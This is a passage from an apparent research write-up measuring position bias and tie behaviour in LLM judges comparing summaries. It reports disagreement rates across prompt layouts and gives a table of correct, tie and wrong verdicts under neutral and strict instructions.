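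The option worked better when the judge first wrote a separate analysis of each summary. The researchers reused these analyses in both orders, and the judge then compared the summaries on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. Together, the option and the analyses reduced total disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with forced choices on the same criteria without the analyses. For GPT-4o-mini with the summaries first, total disagreement fell from 82.2% to 36.4%.

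Part of that improvement comes from a poor baseline. The original prompt, which asked for one overall winner, had produced disagreement on 45.9% of pairs in that setting. With the article first, GPT-4o-mini did worse under the new protocol (36.0%) than under the original prompt (28.0%). The other three judges improved in both layouts.

The consistency also came largely from ties. Under the combined protocol, 51% to 67% of comparisons were ties in both orders, and only 9% to 29% had the same winner in both. When GPT-4o-mini picked a winner in both orders, it picked the same slot twice in 42% to 51% of cases, so position still heavily affected those verdicts. Median disagreement was highest on informativeness (42.7%) and lowest on fluency (4.0%). The study has no human labels, so it can't show whether the ties were correct.

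Usami and colleagues tested labelled pairs and found that a stricter instruction can turn correct choices into ties. Under the neutral instruction, the judge had to declare a tie if the responses were substantially equivalent. Under the strict one, it could pick a winner only when one response had a material advantage. Each row covers 204 calls on the 102 labelled pairs, including one invalid answer from Qwen2.5-32B under the strict instruction.

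| Judge | Instruction | Correct | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | strict | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | strict | 162 | 14 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-120b | neutral | 182 | 12 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | strict | 177 | 15 | 12 |

For Qwen2.5-32B, the strict instruction removed 19 wrong choices but also 48 correct ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong label does much more harm than a missing one. With the same instruction, Qwen3.6-35B and gpt-oss-120b made fewer correct choices and slightly more wrong ones.

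Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy also fell by different amounts in the two orders, from 87% to 46% in one but only from 78% to 72% in the other. Judging each pair once, in a random order, would have revealed this difference across the whole set, but not which pairs lost a correct verdict in only one order.
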